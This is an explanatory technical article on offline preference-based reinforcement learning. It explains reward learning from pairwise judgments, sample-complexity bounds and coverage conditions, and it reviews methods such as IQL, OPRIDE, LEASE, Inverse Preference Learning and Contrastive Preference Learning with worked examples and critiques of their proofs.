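# Why offline preference-based reinforcement learning works in experiments but mostly lacks sample-complexity guarantees

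## What is offline preference-based learning, and what would a guarantee promise?

Offline preference-based reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program on stored data, consisting of logs of past behavior and judgments about which of two pieces of behavior is better. The program can't gather new experience or ask for new judgments while it trains. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead uses a numerical reward for every action, and usually a simulator in which the program can practice as much as it needs.

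Both departures have practical motives. Engineers often struggle to write down a reward that captures what they want from, say, a robot arm. *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization* (Kang and Oh, 2026) points out that measuring the reward can require expensive equipment such as motion capture, and that a poor reward spoils the training. A person can compare two clips without writing or measuring a reward. Learning only from stored data matters where trial and error does harm. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives the examples of clinical trials and online education, where patients and students are part of the environment, accurate simulators of them are hard to build, and a learner's early mistakes affect real people.

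### The setting

A task runs in episodes of H steps. At each step the program observes a state s, such as the joint angles of a robot arm and the position of a drawer, and takes an action a, such as a motor command. The environment then moves to a new state with probabilities P⋆ that depend only on the current state and action. (A star marks a true quantity that the learner does not know.) Such a task is called a Markov decision process. A trajectory τ = (s₁, a₁, …, s_H, a_H) is one whole episode, and a segment is a short stretch of a trajectory. Each step earns a reward r⋆(s, a), and the return r⋆(τ) is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory. In preference-based learning, the rewards are part of the model of the task, but the learner never observes them.

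A policy π assigns probabilities to the actions in each state. Its value V(π) is its average return, and the best policy, π⋆, has the highest value. Many algorithms also estimate a value function Q(s, a), the average sum of rewards from the current step to the end of the episode if the program takes action a in state s and then follows π. A Markov policy looks only at the current state and step. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) also allows policies that depend on everything that has happened so far, because it lets the reward depend on the whole trajectory, as many scores for generated text do.

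The stored trajectories come from a behavior policy μ, which may be a mixture of good and bad policies. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Kang and Oh, 2025) assumes the learner has M pairs of trajectories, with a label showing which trajectory in each pair is better, and N further pairs without labels. The learner gets information about reward from the labels and learns how the environment responds to actions from the unlabeled trajectories. The two datasets may overlap, since one can log a lot of behavior and collect labels for only a small part of it. In the paper's robot-arm experiments, M is 500 or 1,000, and the pairs are made of 25-step segments rather than whole episodes.

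### From judgments to a reward model

Learning from labels takes an assumption about how the labels arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(τ¹ preferred to τ⁰) = σ(r⋆(τ¹) − r⋆(τ⁰)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. If two trajectories have equal returns, a labeler is equally likely to prefer either one, and as the gap between their returns widens, the labeler becomes more likely to prefer the better one. The probabilities depend only on this gap, so adding 10 to every return doesn't change them, and no number of labels can determine the absolute level of the return.

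A reward model r is a function, in practice usually a neural network, that predicts the reward of each step. The standard way to fit it is maximum likelihood: pick the r under which the observed labels were most probable. Write τₘ⁺ for the preferred trajectory in pair m and τₘ⁻ for the other. Maximum likelihood then minimizes the loss

L(r) = − Σₘ log σ(r(τₘ⁺) − r(τₘ⁻)).

Suppose the three steps of trajectory A earn true rewards of 1, 0 and 1, and those of trajectory B earn 0, 1 and 0. The returns are 2 and 1, so a judge picks A with probability σ(1), about 73%. The table compares three candidate reward models on this pair.

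| Return of A minus return of B, under the model | Loss when the judge picks A | Loss when the judge picks B | Average loss at the true 73% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 1 (the truth) | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.86 |

After a single judgment in favor of A, the third model would have the lowest loss. Over many judgments, an overconfident model incurs a large loss on the occasional vote for B, and the average loss is lowest at the true difference of 1. The loss depends only on each trajectory's total reward, so a model that assigns rewards of 2, 0 and 0 to A's steps has the same loss on this pair as the true model. Only comparisons among other trajectories can show which of A's steps should receive the reward.

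### What a sample-complexity bound contains

Sample complexity is the amount of data that suffices for a near-optimal policy. A bound on it has the following shape. Choose a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. If M and N both exceed stated amounts, then with probability at least 1 − δ the algorithm returns a policy π̂ with

V(π⋆) − V(π̂) ≤ ε.

Such a policy is ε-optimal. For example, if returns range from 0 to 10, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of the datasets that μ might generate would lead to a policy within half a point of the best.

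A sample-complexity guarantee covers the worst case. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) describes an upper bound as a number of samples with which a particular algorithm solves every task that meets the stated conditions. A lower bound is a number of samples below which every algorithm fails on at least one such task. When the two bounds match, no algorithm can do better in the worst case without further assumptions.

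For the labeled pairs, the requirement that Kang and Oh proved in 2025 is typical:

M of the order of C_tr² κ² H log(|R|/δ) / ε².

"Of the order of" hides a constant factor, so we can tell how the number of labels needed scales but not the number itself. Halving ε quadruples the number of labels needed, while cutting δ from 5% to 0.05% increases it only slightly, because δ is inside a logarithm. The required N depends on the sizes of two other classes, one of possible environment dynamics and one of value functions, and it rises more steeply than the required M as ε shrinks. Each remaining symbol stands for an assumption about the data or the task.

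The **coverage** coefficient C_tr measures how well the stored behavior covers the behavior one hopes to learn. A simpler version, C_st, compares single steps. It is the probability that a target policy visits state s and takes action a at step h, divided by the probability that the behavior policy does so, at whichever s, a and h make this ratio largest. If C_st is 3, the target policy reaches no state-action pair at any step more than three times as often as the behavior policy does. C_tr is the largest such ratio for whole trajectories, and it can be enormously larger than C_st.

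Jiang and Xie illustrate the difference with an example that has one state and two actions. The behavior policy chooses between the actions by a fair coin toss at every step, and the target policy always takes the first. At each step, the target policy is twice as likely as the behavior policy to take the first action, so C_st = 2. But a full trajectory in the data matches the target's with probability 1/2^H, so C_tr = 2^H, which is about 34 million for 25 steps. Zhan and colleagues proved that, for any C and any horizon H, C_st can equal C while C_tr equals C^H.

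They also use a finer coefficient, which counts only errors that are possible with rewards in the chosen class. It never exceeds √C_tr. In the coin-tossing example, if the return is a sum of per-step rewards, it equals √(H/2), which is about 3.5 for 25 steps, while √C_tr is roughly 5,800. The size of a bound therefore depends a good deal on which measure of coverage its proof can use.

Coverage conditions also differ in which policies the data must cover. Single-policy coverage requires the ratio to be finite for one good policy, such as π⋆. All-policy coverage requires it to stay bounded for every policy the learner might consider. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) note in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* that data from the best policy itself give a single-policy coefficient of exactly 1. All-policy coverage is much more demanding. In Go, as Che observes,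 almost every position is reachable under some policy, so the data would have to include nearly all positions, and the coefficient would grow with their number.

**Realizability and class size.** The learner searches a class R of candidate rewards, and realizability means that the true reward r⋆ is in R. Proofs usually make the same assumption about the dynamics and sometimes about the value functions. With a neural network, one can only hope that the network is large enough for this to hold. A larger class requires more data, but the requirement grows with the logarithm of the class size |R|, so doubling the number of candidates makes little difference. For infinite classes, the number of distinguishable candidates replaces |R|. If rewards are linear in d known features, the logarithm of that number grows roughly in proportion to d.

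In supervised learning, where a program learns to predict labels from examples, realizability and enough data are generally sufficient. Jiang and Xie stress that in reinforcement learning they often are not. Algorithms that estimate value functions build each estimate on the estimate for the next step, so errors compound. Many proofs therefore add a stronger condition called Bellman completeness, which requires that the one-step update of any function in the class also be in the class. Che points out that adding functions to a class can destroy completeness, though never realizability, so a bigger network is not automatically safer.

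The last factor, the curvature constant κ, is one over the smallest slope of the sigmoid on the range of possible return differences. It is large when some labels carry little information about the size of a difference. When two trajectories have similar returns, a change in the gap visibly shifts the share of votes each one gets. But a judge picks the better trajectory 99.75% of the time when the returns differ by 6 and 99.97% of the time when they differ by 8, so a hundred labels will look about the same in both cases. κ grows roughly exponentially with the range of returns.

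### Results that fall short of a bound

Several kinds of theoretical result are weaker than a sample-complexity guarantee. One is consistency, which means that an estimate approaches the truth as the amount of data goes to infinity. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves a theorem of this type alongside finite-sample ones. When labelers rank K answers instead of two, the reward can be estimated from whole rankings or from the pairs within them. In the limit of many rankings, both estimates converge to the true reward, and the one from whole rankings has lower variance. That is a good reason to use whole rankings, but the limiting result doesn't establish how many rankings are enough.

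An asymptotic guarantee can hide how much data a method needs. The clearest example is importance sampling, a classical way to evaluate a new policy from old data. It reweights each stored trajectory by how much more likely that trajectory is under the new policy than under the old one. The resulting estimate is correct on average and converges to the true value, but the number of trajectories in the guarantee grows with the horizon H like C^H, where C is the largest ratio between the two policies' action probabilities. In the coin-tossing example with 50 steps, that factor is about 10¹⁵. Jiang and Xie use this case to argue for finite-sample results in reinforcement learning, because an asymptotic statement would treat the exponential factor as a constant and omit it.

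Another kind of result, a convergence theorem, shows that training reaches a minimum, or at least a stable point, of a loss computed from the stored data. That minimum may still be a bad policy if the data are thin or the loss is the wrong one. Kang and Oh make this distinction when discussing 2024 work by Shen and colleagues, who also cast preference learning as a two-player game, but with fresh interaction. Shen and colleagues proved that their optimization converges, which does not by itself yield a sample-complexity guarantee.

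The result easiest to mistake for a full guarantee is a bound on the error of the reward model. Under the assumptions above, maximum likelihood achieves

average of [(r̂(τ⁰) − r̂(τ¹)) − (r⋆(τ⁰) − r⋆(τ¹))]² ≲ κ² log(|R|/δ) / M,

where r̂ is the fitted reward. This is a genuine finite-sample statement, and most full proofs begin with it. But the average runs over pairs drawn from the behavior policy. A kind of trajectory that turns up once in ten thousand pairs can have a wildly wrong predicted return and barely move the average, and a policy that maximizes predicted return will head for exactly such trajectories.

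Zhu and colleagues proved that this worry can be justified. They constructed a one-step task with four actions in which the fitted reward converges at the normal rate when measured along the directions that the data compare. But the policy that takes the action with the highest fitted reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparisons above one. On the same task, the shortfall shrinks like 1/√n for an algorithm that discounts poorly compared actions, where n is the number of comparisons.

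### Why stored data call for pessimism

That discounting is an instance of pessimism, which means judging a policy by the worst reward or model still consistent with the data. An example from Rashidinejad and colleagues shows why pessimism is useful, even with numerical rewards and a single decision. The best action always pays 1/2. Every other action pays 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0, so its expected reward is 1/4. The log contains the best action a thousand times and one of the others once. With probability 1/4, that single try paid 1, which gives the inferior action the higher average in the log. With ten inferior actions, each tried once, the chance that at least one of them paid 1 is 94%. An offline learner can't correct this error by trying the lucky action again, as a learner that could keep experimenting soon would.

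The learner can correct for this by subtracting from each average a penalty that shrinks as the number of tries grows. With two actions and a 5% failure probability, the paper's formula gives a penalty of about 0.05 after a thousand tries and about 1.48 after one. The best action then scores 0.45 and the lucky one −0.48, so the learner chooses correctly. Choosing by raw averages can go wrong even on favorable data. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that for any dataset size from 500 upward, there are tasks where the best action makes up over 90% of the expected data and choosing by raw averages still loses nearly 0.3 in expectation.

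A pessimistic learner passes over an excellent action that was rarely tried. When the best action is known to make up more than half of the N logged tries, copying the most frequent action gives an error that shrinks exponentially with N, while the guaranteed error bound for the penalized average shrinks only like 1/√N.

With preferences in place of rewards, the uncertainty lies in the reward function as a whole. Let R̂ be the set of rewards that explain the labels almost as well as the best-fitting one. A pessimistic learner chooses the policy π that maximizes

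the minimum, over r in R̂, of V_r(π) − V_r(μ),

where V_r is the value computed with reward r. The learner subtracts the value of the behavior policy because labels reveal only differences in return. The subtraction has a useful side effect: μ itself always scores zero, so the worst case can never force the learner to settle for a policy that looks worse than the one behind the data.

### Methods without bounds, and bounds without methods

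A common recipe in experiments fits a reward model by maximum likelihood and then runs a standard offline algorithm on the predicted rewards, without explicitly searching for a worst-case reward. It is a strong baseline, but its results vary enough between tasks that a theoretical guarantee would be useful. With 1,000 labels on simulated robot-arm tasks, Kang and Oh measured a 98.4% success rate for opening a drawer but only 8.5% for pressing a button from above. The same offline algorithm reaches 88.3% on the button task with the true rewards.

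*Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) compares earlier methods and shows that few had both a sample-complexity guarantee and a practical implementation. OPRL, which learns a reward first, and Inverse Preference Learning, which uses no separate reward model, both run in practice but have no such guarantee. Zhan and colleagues' FREEHAND and the later Sim-OPRL have guarantees for general classes of reward, but they require optimizing over sets like R̂, which nobody can do with neural networks. Zhu and colleagues' method has both a bound and a workable implementation, but only if the reward is linear in known features.

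Since 2025 some algorithms have combined a bound for general classes with code that trains neural networks, but each has a drawback. APPO, from Kang and Oh, needs coverage of only one good policy, but the number of unlabeled trajectories it needs grows like 1/ε⁴, so halving the tolerance ε takes sixteen times as many. Their 2026 successor, PVO, reduces this to 1/ε², the rate APPO already had for labeled pairs, but its bound requires all-policy coverage. Wang and Zhou reach 1/ε² with coverage of a single good policy. Their bound has an extra factor for how far the policies produced during training stray from the data, and the size of that factor depends on the training run.

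## How do the methods that first learn a reward work?

The common two-stage method first fits a reward model (reward learning), then runs a standard offline algorithm on the model's predictions (policy learning). Paul Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that it works with neural networks when the program can keep practicing, and Daniel Shin and colleagues adapted it to stored data in 2021. OPRL, the 2023 version of their method, is still a baseline in 2026 comparisons.

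### The two stages

In the first stage, a network takes a single state and action and outputs a reward. The sum of its outputs over a segment, typically 25 or 50 steps long, is the segment's predicted return. Training adjusts the network to minimize the likelihood loss L(r) from the previous section, with a tie counting as half a vote for each segment. The network learns how to reward single steps from many overlapping comparisons. For example, if segments in which the gripper touches the drawer handle are repeatedly preferred, the loss falls when the touching steps get higher rewards.

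In the second stage, the reward model first adds an estimated reward r̂ to each logged transition (s, a, s′), where s′ is the next state, giving (s, a, r̂, s′). A model trained on a few hundred comparisons can label a million logged steps this way. An offline learner then trains a policy on the relabeled data as if r̂ were the true reward.

Since labels can't determine the absolute level of the return, the learned rewards may be too high or too low by the same constant at every step. The constant is harmless if all episodes have the same length. If an episode can end early, a positive constant favors policies that prolong it, and a negative one favors policies that finish quickly.

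### Implicit Q-learning

The usual offline learner is implicit Q-learning (IQL), which *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduced for data with true rewards. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used it for every method in its main comparison, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches it.

Ordinary Q-learning trains the value function Q(s, a) toward the target

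r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

The discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less and replaces a fixed horizon. The target combines one step's reward with the network's own estimate of what follows, which makes it a temporal-difference target. The maximum runs over all actions, including those that nobody tried in state s′. The network can only guess the values of these untried actions, and the maximum tends to select guesses that are too high. An offline learner can't try the overrated action and correct its estimate, so the error spreads to the estimates for earlier states.

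A safer target uses the value of the next action in the log instead of the maximum value. But this estimates the value of the behavior policy, which may be a poor guide to what a better policy could achieve. Kostrikov and colleagues tested this in a U-shaped maze, with one good trajectory and 99 random ones as data. The estimated values shrank too quickly with distance from the goal, and the resulting policy was far from optimal.

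IQL instead estimates the value of the best actions that appear in the data, without evaluating any others. It does so with expectiles, which generalize the average. The α-expectile of a random quantity X is the number m that minimizes

E[ |α − 1(X < m)| · (X − m)² ],

where 1(X < m) is 1 if X falls below m and 0 otherwise. (The original paper writes τ for α.) At α = 0.5, errors in both directions have the same weight, and m is the mean. At α = 0.9, a value above m has nine times the weight of one below it, which pulls m up toward the largest values. Suppose that in some state the behavior policy takes an action worth 10 one time in ten, and otherwise takes actions worth 0. The mean is 1, but the expectile is 2.1 at α = 0.7, 5 at α = 0.9 and 9.2 at α = 0.99.

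IQL trains three networks, each with its own loss. All the averages run over logged transitions:

1. V(s), a value for the state alone, minimizes E[ |α − 1(Q(s, a) < V(s))| · (Q(s, a) − V(s))² ].
2. Q(s, a) minimizes the temporal-difference loss E[ (r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))² ].
3. The policy π minimizes −E[ exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))) · log π(a | s) ].

The first loss makes V(s) an upper expectile of Q over the actions logged in s. The second is a squared error, which averages over the randomness in transitions. If the expectile loss were applied to the whole target, a mediocre action that once happened to lead to a good state would look good.

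The third loss, advantage-weighted regression, trains the policy to copy logged actions, giving more weight to those with a higher advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s). With β = 3, the setting Kostrikov and colleagues used for simulated walking and running, an action with an advantage of 1 has about 20 times the weight of an action with an advantage of 0, and an action with an advantage of −1 has about a twentieth of that weight. With β = 0, the policy copies all logged actions with equal weight.

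Kostrikov and colleagues proved that as α approaches 1, V(s) approaches the value of the best policy that uses only actions the behavior policy takes with positive probability. The theorem gives no sample-complexity bound, because it assumes that V and Q minimize their losses exactly, with averages over the true data distribution instead of a finite sample. It also leaves out the policy step. In practice, people run the algorithm with α at 0.7 or 0.9, which is some way from the limit. If the good action in the example above appeared once in a thousand tries, V would come within 10% of that action's value only if α were about 0.9999 or higher. At that setting, the estimate would depend almost entirely on the few logged instances of the action, and Kostrikov and colleagues note that a larger α makes the optimization harder.

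IQL avoids errors about actions missing from the log, but it has no way to handle errors in the learned reward. If the reward model overestimates a logged action, that action gets a high Q-value and then a high weight in the imitation step.

### Rewards that depend on history

The standard reward model assumes that a step's reward depends only on the current state and action, and that labelers give every step equal weight. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, questioned both assumptions. A person who watches a clip may judge a late movement in light of an earlier one, and may base the verdict on one striking moment. Their model is

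P(τ¹ preferred to τ⁰) = σ( Σₜ wₜ¹ r̂ₜ¹ − Σₜ wₜ⁰ r̂ₜ⁰ ).

Here a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, computes both r̂ₜ and the weight wₜ. Its first layers compute r̂ₜ from the steps of the segment up to t. A final attention layer computes the weights, which add up to 1, from the whole segment.

During relabeling, the network receives the most recent steps, and r̂ₜ becomes the reward, without the weights. So even if the model predicts preferences perfectly, the policy maximizes a sum of rewards that differs from the weighted sum in the preference model. A moment with a large weight in the labelers' judgments gets extra weight in policy learning only through the size of r̂ₜ.

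The richer model helped most in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze. Across four datasets, IQL averaged 49 points with the richer model's rewards, 20 with those of a standard network trained on the same human labels, and 59 with the task's own rewards. On robot-arm tasks, the richer model's advantage over the standard network was under two points.

*LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists Preference Transformer among the methods that have no guarantee for either the reward model or the policy. IQL's limit theorem doesn't provide one, because it assumes a reward that depends only on the current state and action. When the reward depends on history, the best action may too, and a function Q(s, a) cannot represent that. Preference Transformer is still a common reference point. Yang and colleagues, for example, used it as a baseline in 2026 and adopted its architecture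 for their own comparison.

### Getting more from each judgment

Human judgments are expensive, so several variants are designed to learn more from each one. One is listwise reward estimation (LiRE), which Choi and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to Yang and colleagues, it replaces separate pairs with ranked lists that people build through successive comparisons.

A ranking of 16 segments gives the order of all 120 pairs, but building it takes at most 49 comparisons if each new segment is placed by binary search. The segment is compared first with the middle of the ranking, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. A ranking also carries some information about the size of differences. If A ranks above B and B above C, then A's lead over C must be larger than its lead over B.

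Errors in the labeler's judgments can carry over to the extra pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a labeler sometimes prefers the worse segment, and one such answer early in the search can put a segment on the wrong side of half the list. Many of the derived pairs then share the same error, so they don't count as 120 separate labels in a proof that requires independence. The theorem on rankings by Zhu and colleagues applies to rewards that are linear in known features, so it doesn't settle whether LiRE has a guarantee. Kang and Oh described their 2025 algorithm as the first computationally efficient one with a sample-complexity bound, which implies that they knew of none for LiRE. LiRE is a strong baseline in experiments. In the 2026 comparison by Yang and colleagues, it outscored Preference Transformer on all ten robot-arm tasks and trailed their own method, OPRIDE, on nine.

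OPRIDE selects the pairs that people should label. This relaxes the offline setting a little, because the behavior data stay fixed but the learner requests judgments one at a time. In each round, it trains several reward models on resampled versions of the labels collected so far, and then a value function for each reward model. The next query is the pair of stored segments A and B for which two of the value functions, Vᵢ and Vⱼ, give the largest

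|(Vᵢ(A) − Vᵢ(B)) − (Vⱼ(A) − Vⱼ(B))|.

If Vᵢ puts A five points above B and Vⱼ puts B one point above A, the score is 6.

OPRL instead chooses queries on which the reward models themselves disagree. Yang and colleagues show the drawback with an example in which two actions have very uncertain immediate rewards but lead to a dead end. Two other actions have immediate rewards known to be zero but lead to a state with high future returns. OPRL's rule would lead to a query about the first two actions, even though the best policy would never take either. In a simulated sweeping task with ten labels, scores were 29 with random queries, 18 with queries chosen by reward disagreement and 79 with OPRIDE's rule.

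The second component of OPRIDE addresses overoptimization, in which a policy favors behavior whose reward the model overestimates. In each training batch, OPRIDE finds the steps where its estimates of Q vary most and lowers the discount factor there. The best results came from lowering it to 0.7 on the top 30% of steps, which cuts the estimated value of everything after such a step by nearly a third. This is pessimistic only if the predicted future value is positive, because a smaller discount factor raises the estimate when that value is negative. Comparisons of equally long segments don't determine the reward's zero point, so the method relies on the convention that rewards lie between 0 and 1, which can't be verified from the labels.

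The evidence for this component is weaker than the evidence for the query rule. With random queries, the lower discount beat a penalty on uncertain rewards on six of seven tasks. A second comparison is meant to isolate the same choice within the full method, but its penalty scores are identical on every task to those from random queries, so the two variants it compares apparently also differ in how they choose queries.

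Yang and colleagues also proved a finite-sample bound. With N stored data points and K queries, the expected shortfall from the best policy is at most of the order of

√( C† log(N|Q||Π|) / (N(1 − γ)²) ) + √( κ d log(K|ΔR|) / (K(1 − γ)) ).

The first term is the error from limited behavior data, and the second is the error from limited judgments. |Q|, |Π| and |ΔR| are the sizes of the classes of value functions, policies and return differences, and κ is the curvature constant. C† measures coverage as how much larger Bellman errors can be under the best policy than in the data. The Eluder dimension d is roughly the length of the longest series of trajectory pairs in which each pair's return difference can't be predicted, even approximately, from those of the earlier pairs. The theorem also assumes realizability and Bellman completeness.

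This bound applies to a different algorithm from the one in the experiments. The analyzed version constructs the set of all return functions compatible with the labels, computes a pessimistic value function for each, and finds the two candidate policies whose comparison is most uncertain. It then runs both policies in the environment to generate the next pair, and finally returns an average of all the policies it selected. The tested version replaces these sets with a handful of networks, draws its queries from stored segments, and trains its policy with IQL. The theorem also does not cover the lowered discount.

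A companion theorem uses stored trajectories instead of fresh ones, which adds a third error term that shrinks like 1/√N. It still requires the sets, and its proof omits the derivation of the new term as standard. Both proofs also apply the best policy's coverage coefficient to value estimates for every policy. As written, that step would need something closer to all-policy coverage.

### Labels from a learned model

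LEASE, a method by Liu and colleagues, starts from 100 labels and generates more labeled pairs itself. It first learns a model of the environment's dynamics from the stored transitions, then runs the current policy in this model to produce new segments. An ensemble of three reward models, pretrained on the real labels, predicts which of two segments a person would prefer, and these predictions serve as pseudo-labels.

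A generated pair enters the training set only if the ensemble's average probability for the predicted winner exceeds a threshold (0.85 or 0.95, depending on the task) and the spread between the three models' predictions is small. The reward models then train on both real and generated pairs, while an existing offline learner trains the policy. Liu and colleagues used IQL and conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers value estimates for actions outside the data.

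With CQL on six simulated walking and running datasets, LEASE averaged 64.4 points, almost the same as the 64.5 that an earlier study reported for the standard method with 2,000 labels. With IQL, LEASE averaged 66.4 and the standard method 77.9, so the generated pairs did not make up for the missing labels in that case.

The paper contains two theoretical results. The first is a bound on the reward model's expected loss when it predicts preferences. With probability at least 1 − δ,

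expected loss ≤ training loss + ηΩ + 4𝔎 + 3√( log(2/δ) / (2(N_l + N_u)) ).

N_l and N_u are the numbers of real and generated pairs, and 𝔎 measures how easily the class of reward models can fit random noise. η is an assumed upper limit on the share of wrong pseudo-labels, and Ω is the largest possible loss on one pair. Generating more pairs shrinks the last term but not ηΩ, which can be substantial. On three robot-hand tasks, the pseudo-labels were right 87.4% of the time on average after filtering (85.4% without it), so η is about 0.13. If the model ever gives the actual label only a 5% chance, Ω is at least about 3 and ηΩ is at least about 0.38. For comparison, a model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.69.

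The proof also treats all the pairs as independent draws from one distribution. But in LEASE, the generated pairs come from a learned model and a changing policy, and LEASE uses the reward models to help select which pairs to keep. Even where the bound applies, it covers only the error in predicting preferences, not the error in single-step rewards or the quality of the policy.

The second result, which the authors call a safe improvement guarantee, does concern the policy. It has the form

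V(μ) − V(π̂) ≤ ξ + (1 + C_R) / (1 − γ) × (terms that shrink like 1/√N),

where N is now the number of labeled pairs. The comparison is with the behavior policy μ, not with the best policy, so a learner that merely copied the data would have a shortfall of zero. ξ stands for whatever the offline learner loses on its own, and the theorem leaves that to the analysis of the learner. The term for reward error assumes a reward model trained on the preference dataset alone, so the guarantee doesn't cover the generated pairs, the main novelty of LEASE.

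The coverage coefficient C_R is the average reward error under the learned policy divided by the average reward error in the data, with signs kept in both averages. Its size depends on the outcome of training, so nobody can use it to decide in advance how many labels to collect. It can also be infinite, because the denominator is zero if the model overestimates the reward by 1 on half of the data and underestimates it by 1 on the other half.

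The proof of the guarantee is also invalid. It requires the average difference between true and learned reward on the stored data to shrink as comparisons accumulate. But a learned reward that exceeds the true one by 0.5 at every step predicts every preference correctly, and the average difference stays at 0.5 for any number of labels. The derivation misses this because it adds the errors on the two segments when it should subtract one from the other. Subtracting the behavior policy's value, as the pessimistic objective in the previous section does, would remove the problem of the constant offset. The derivation also takes 1/4 as the smallest slope of the sigmoid, when 1/4 is the largest. Using the smallest slope would bring back the factor κ, which is missing from the stated bound.

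## How do the methods that skip the reward model work?

In the two-stage method, errors in the learned reward carry over to the value estimates and then to the policy. Several methods avoid a separate reward network by writing the preference probability in terms of a value function or a policy. Most keep the Bradley–Terry sigmoid but compute each segment's score from the value function or policy, which they train directly by maximum likelihood.

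### A reward implied by the value function

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, start from the Bellman equation. For a fixed policy, the value of an action is its reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. Solving for the reward gives

r_Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)].

If an action is worth 8, the next state is worth 7 on average and γ is 0.99, the implied reward is 8 − 6.93 = 1.07. Hejna and Sadigh prove that, for a fixed policy, every Q corresponds to exactly one reward and every reward to exactly one Q. A network for Q therefore already contains a reward model, and r_Q can replace r in the Bradley–Terry formula:

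P(τ¹ preferred to τ⁰) = σ( Σₜ r_Q(sₜ¹, aₜ¹) − Σₜ r_Q(sₜ⁰, aₜ⁰) ).

Fitting Q to the labels this way isn't enough, for two reasons. Q could explain the labels perfectly and still be the value function of a bad policy. Also, adding a constant c to every reward changes no predicted preference but raises Q by c/(1 − γ), or 100c at γ = 0.99, so Q can keep growing during training. Inverse Preference Learning (IPL) deals with the first problem by taking V from an offline algorithm that approximates the best policy's values. It deals with the second by penalizing large implied rewards. With IQL as the offline algorithm, training repeats three updates:

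1. Q moves to lower the preference loss plus λ times the average of r_Q(s, a)².
2. V moves toward an upper expectile of Q.
3. The policy moves toward the logged actions, weighted by advantage.

The preference loss uses the labeled pairs, while the penalty and the other two updates also use unlabeled data. Removing the penalty lowered the score on a simulated hopping task from 74 to 10.

Hejna and Sadigh's main theorem concerns convergence. Let r̂ be the reward that minimizes the preference loss plus the penalty. IPL then converges to the optimal policy for r̂, under these conditions:

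- The task has a finite table of states and actions, with a separate value for each entry.
- Each minimization is exact.
- The underlying reinforcement learning algorithm converges to the optimal policy for a given reward.
- The penalty makes the loss strictly convex, so that r̂ is unique.

A second result shows that the squared penalty meets the last condition if it applies to every state-action pair, including those missing from the data, but the experiments apply it only to logged pairs. For algorithms that estimate the optimal values directly, the proof also assumes convergence and only identifies the limit.

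That limit is the policy a two-stage method would reach with the same penalty and perfect policy learning. So the theorem justifies dropping the reward network, but it doesn't bound the distance between r̂ and the true reward r⋆. In a finite table, the penalty sets r̂ to 0 for every state-action pair that appears in no labeled segment. If the compared segments have equal length, the values of r̂ also add up to 0 over the table, so some are negative unless all are zero. An untried action can then have a higher estimated reward than actions from losing segments, which is the opposite of pessimism. IQL avoids untried actions in practice, but the optimal policy in the theorem can choose them.

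PVO, the 2026 algorithm by Kang and Oh, needs extra components and assumptions for its finite-sample bound. Like the methods that skip the reward model, it computes the reward implied by Q, but it fits this reward to a separately learned reward model. Besides all-policy coverage, the bound assumes a realizable reward and a class of value functions that contains the values of every policy. The analyzed version also learns a transition model to compute the average E[V(s′)].

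A log contains only one next state per step, and using its value in place of the average over possible next states is exact only if transitions are deterministic. Suppose an action has Q = 5 and true reward 0, and leads with equal chance to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0. With γ close to 1, the implied reward is about −5 after the first outcome and +5 after the second. Averaging these implied rewards would remove the error, but it remains when a sigmoid is applied to each outcome separately. A bound for IPL in random environments would have to account for this error.

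### Preferences that reflect regret

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, change the assumption about what people compare. Suppose a task pays a reward only at a goal, and neither of two clips reaches it. Their returns are equal, so the usual model predicts a coin toss, even if one clip moves toward the goal and the other moves away. Most people would prefer the first. The regret model, which Knox and colleagues proposed in 2022, scores each action by how it compares with the best available behavior. It uses the optimal advantage A⋆(s, a) = Q⋆(s, a) − V⋆(s):

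P(τ¹ preferred to τ⁰) = σ( Σₜ γᵗA⋆(sₜ¹, aₜ¹) − Σₜ γᵗA⋆(sₜ⁰, aₜ⁰) ).

Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) combines this model with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for staying random. The policy maximizes the discounted sum of r(s, a) − T log π(a | s), where the temperature T > 0 sets the value of randomness. A known result for this objective is that the optimal policy satisfies

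π⋆(a | s) = exp(A⋆(s, a)/T), and therefore A⋆(s, a) = T log π⋆(a | s).

So the log-probabilities of the policy can replace the advantages in the preference model. The loss becomes

L(π) = − Σₘ log σ( T [ Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ⁺ | sₜ⁺) − Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ⁻ | sₜ⁻) ] ),

where plus and minus mark the preferred and the other segment of pair m. For example, let T and γ both be 1. If the policy gives the two actions of one segment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and those of the other 0.5 and 0.1, the products are 0.20 and 0.05. The predicted chance that a person prefers the first segment is 0.20/0.25, or 80%.

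CPL trains only a policy, without a value function or an estimate of what happens after each action. On image-based tasks, it used 2.1 million parameters and trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 9.6 million parameters and 16.5 hours for reward learning with IQL. The same derivation gives direct preference optimization, a widely used method for language models, when segments are one step long and start from the same state, and a penalty is added for moving away from a reference policy.

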